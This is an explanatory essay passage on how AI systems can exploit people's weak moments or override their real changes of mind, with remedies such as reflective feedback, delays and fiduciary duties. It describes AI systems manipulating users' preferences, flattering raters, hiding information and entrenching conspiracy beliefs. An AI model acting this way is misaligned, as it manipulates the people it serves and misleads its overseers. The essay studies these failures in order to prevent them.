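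Three of the objectives give the answer most people would want in both cases, but each has a weakness. Final reward is right about Ann only if "the end" comes after her temptation has passed. It also places no limit on how the system influences people, because Bob's original preferences don't count. The natural shifts and constrained objectives are right about Ann only because the offer created the temptation. If she would have been tired and impulsive that evening anyway, both would let the system make use of that. They also make it harder for a system to help people improve in ways they would not have managed alone.

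ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most cautious objective. It would let the system offer Ann $111 now, because she prefers that to her claim in either state, but the buyer would lose a dollar. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings the only policy that meets this objective is to do nothing.

Real-time reward has a further problem when the system can influence people's preferences, and it affects Ann in particular. Each sale scores +1 while she remains merely impulsive, but would score +6.50 if she became permanently less patient, as Ben did. Even if the system lost 50 points through bad scores while making her less patient, ten sales would make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple setting with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's average score after the change can exceed the best average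 available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. Persistence is one sign we use to recognise a real change of mind, but here the system would have produced that persistence.

Making systems more short-sighted doesn't reliably solve this. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which a system that looks one step ahead serves because people click on it. A system that looks further ahead would account for people losing trust and clicking less. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

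Carroll and colleagues argue that chatbot training creates a similar incentive. In standard training from human feedback, people score a reply after reading it, which resembles final reward. A model can then score well by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information, and other researchers have documented such flattery. In the workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) add that users can become emotionally dependent on AI therapists and AI romantic partners, but they use this to motivate their theory and do not measure it. Dependence also would not show that a user's preferences have changed, because a lonely person may keep returning to a companion app out of impulse or habit, or because they have decided that they like it.

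### Ways to protect people from their weak moments

One remedy is to collect *reflective feedback* by asking people what they want when nothing is tempting them. If the system had asked Ann in week 2 whether she wanted offers for her claim in week 4, she would have said no. Milli and colleagues simulated something like this by re-ranking about twenty tweets for each person by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The new top ten were less angry and partisan than the algorithm's choices, and made readers happier.

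One drawback of the re-ranked feed was that it became less partisan mostly by showing fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So people may endorse a one-sided feed on reflection. A Facebook study that Milli and colleagues discuss found the opposite for groups defined by race or religion. Ranking by engagement favoured people's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced this. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally rated tweets by favouring the less hostile ones. That greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side, but it relied on the researchers' view of what a good feed contains. The pool of tweets was also very small, and about half of it came from the engagement algorithm.

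People rarely answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button, so most platforms have little reflective feedback. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount could help a platform tell which content resembles chips and which resembles salad. It could then rely on engagement to judge what users value among the salad-like content.

When users set their own limits, the system doesn't have to infer anything. The phone users who set daily limits for their own apps cut their use for weeks. But Anett John, who studied the Philippine savings accounts with self-chosen penalties, warns that commitments can harm people who choose the wrong one. People might overestimate their income or attention as well as their self-control, or underestimate the chance that something will go wrong. Penalties cause much of this harm, and software can often use a delay instead.

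Suppose Ann sets a rule that she must agree to any sale a week before the money arrives. In week 3 she compares $100 in week 4, worth $90 to her, with her claim, worth $99, and refuses. Someone with Ben's lasting impatience values the same options at $85 and about $79.50, and accepts. The delay prevents impulsive sales and still allows those that reflect a change of mind, and nobody has to decide which kind a sale is. But a naive Ann would see no reason to set the rule, so it would protect her only if it were the default.

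A third approach regulates whoever runs the system. A *fiduciary*, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for the people relying on them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes how to design AI systems that meet such duties. A designer would identify the setting and the people the system serves, assess their best interests, then make the system loyal to them and follow the accepted standards of care. One reason for such duties is that consent protects people poorly online. Few users read the terms they accept, and a system trained to maximise ad clicks can learn to present choices in ways that get uninformed consent, even if nobody designed it to.

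For AI assistants, the proposals that Benthall and Shekman collect would ban conflicts of interest and require systems to disclose their objectives. A loyal assistant could not buy Ann's claim for its owner or arrange the sale for a commission. These rules would remove the worst incentive, but they wouldn't prevent the mistake of the party host, who refills the bowl without any conflict of interest. Loyalty to Ann also doesn't settle which of her selves the assistant should serve. Trustees with several beneficiaries already have a *duty of impartiality*, which lets them weigh people's interests unequally but not out of favouritism or self-interest. Extending that duty to a person's earlier and later selves would stop an assistant from siding with week-4 Ann because she is more profitable, but it wouldn't determine how much weight she deserves. The law in this area is unsettled, and Benthall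 and Shekman take no position on which systems should have these duties.

Kanwal and Tran go furthest, arguing that designers should govern how people's preferences develop. They describe preferences as layered, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to broad values, and want AI systems to keep people's development coherent, free of manipulation and acceptable to them on reflection. A system built this way might detect that selling the claim satisfies a passing want but conflicts with Ann's goal of saving. The framework helps most where reflective feedback works badly, when a system gradually alters what people endorse. But nobody has yet tested the proposal on users. A system that protected coherence might also have treated the young Russian's move from socialism to landowning as damage to repair because it broke with his earlier values, even though the change was sincere.

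### Overriding a real change of mind

The Russian's case is an example of the opposite error, in which a system dismisses a real change of mind as weakness. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order her a burger. If she is just hungry and tired, the assistant should probably refuse. But her health may have recovered, or she may have decided after months of dieting that the diet isn't worth it. An assistant that always follows the earlier instruction would refuse in all three cases.

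This is the initial reward objective in the table above. Carroll and colleagues show that a system with this objective may go beyond refusing and actively prevent people from changing. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, and later starts to doubt them, its best policy is to show him more conspiracy content until the doubts go away. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because the system would have kept him from changing before he answered.

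The argument over payday loans, which are small loans at very high rates, is about the same two errors. According to *Are High Interest Loans Predatory* (2020), Americans borrowed $35 billion from storefront and online payday lenders in 2016 and paid $6 billion in interest and fees. If borrowers judge their own interests correctly, restricting the loans makes them worse off. If they have self-control problems, they may borrow too much. Critics of a 2017 US rule said it would cut off credit when people most needed it. Carol, who has a bill to pay and no cash, would agree. Like an impulsive customer, she accepts an offer that she would refuse at another time, but she is right to accept it.

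The effect of banning the sale of $110 claims for $100 depends heavily on the mix of customers. By a rough calculation, the ban leaves each Ann $10 better off, if we take the long-run view of her interests. Each Ben is $6.50 worse off by his present ranking. Each Carol is $10 worse off, because $100 on the day is worth $120 to her and she gets only the $110. If all the sellers are Anns and Bens, the ban does more good than harm only if at least 40% are Anns. If they are Anns and Carols, more than half must be Anns. A regulator can't assume there are that many Anns, since few of Halevy's students had her exact pattern, though that count may understate present bias.

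The two errors are also hard to detect for different reasons. When a system exploits impulses, people accept its offers, which looks like evidence that they are satisfied. Overriding changes of mind leads to complaints, but these look like relapses to anyone who already believes that the person is being weak. Since the system blocks the new choice, no one can observe whether the person would have been happy with it.

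Some remedies do less harm to people who have changed their minds. A ban on outsized penalties leaves loans available and removes a feature that earns lenders money mainly when borrowers misjudge themselves. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, such a ban can help naive borrowers without hurting sophisticated ones if lenders know each borrower's β. If lenders don't know it, some sophisticated borrowers are worse off because they lose the cheap terms that naive borrowers' penalties paid for. Total welfare still rises as long as naive borrowers aren't too naive.

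The week's notice also works fairly well for people who have changed their minds. The woman on the diet couldn't get a burger tonight, but she could cancel her old instruction by ordering one today for next week. Carol's bill can't wait a week, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies, as the Philippine savings accounts had for hospital stays and deaths. An impulsive person could abuse that exception. A longer wait would stop more impulses, but it would hold people who have sincerely changed their minds to their old instructions for longer.
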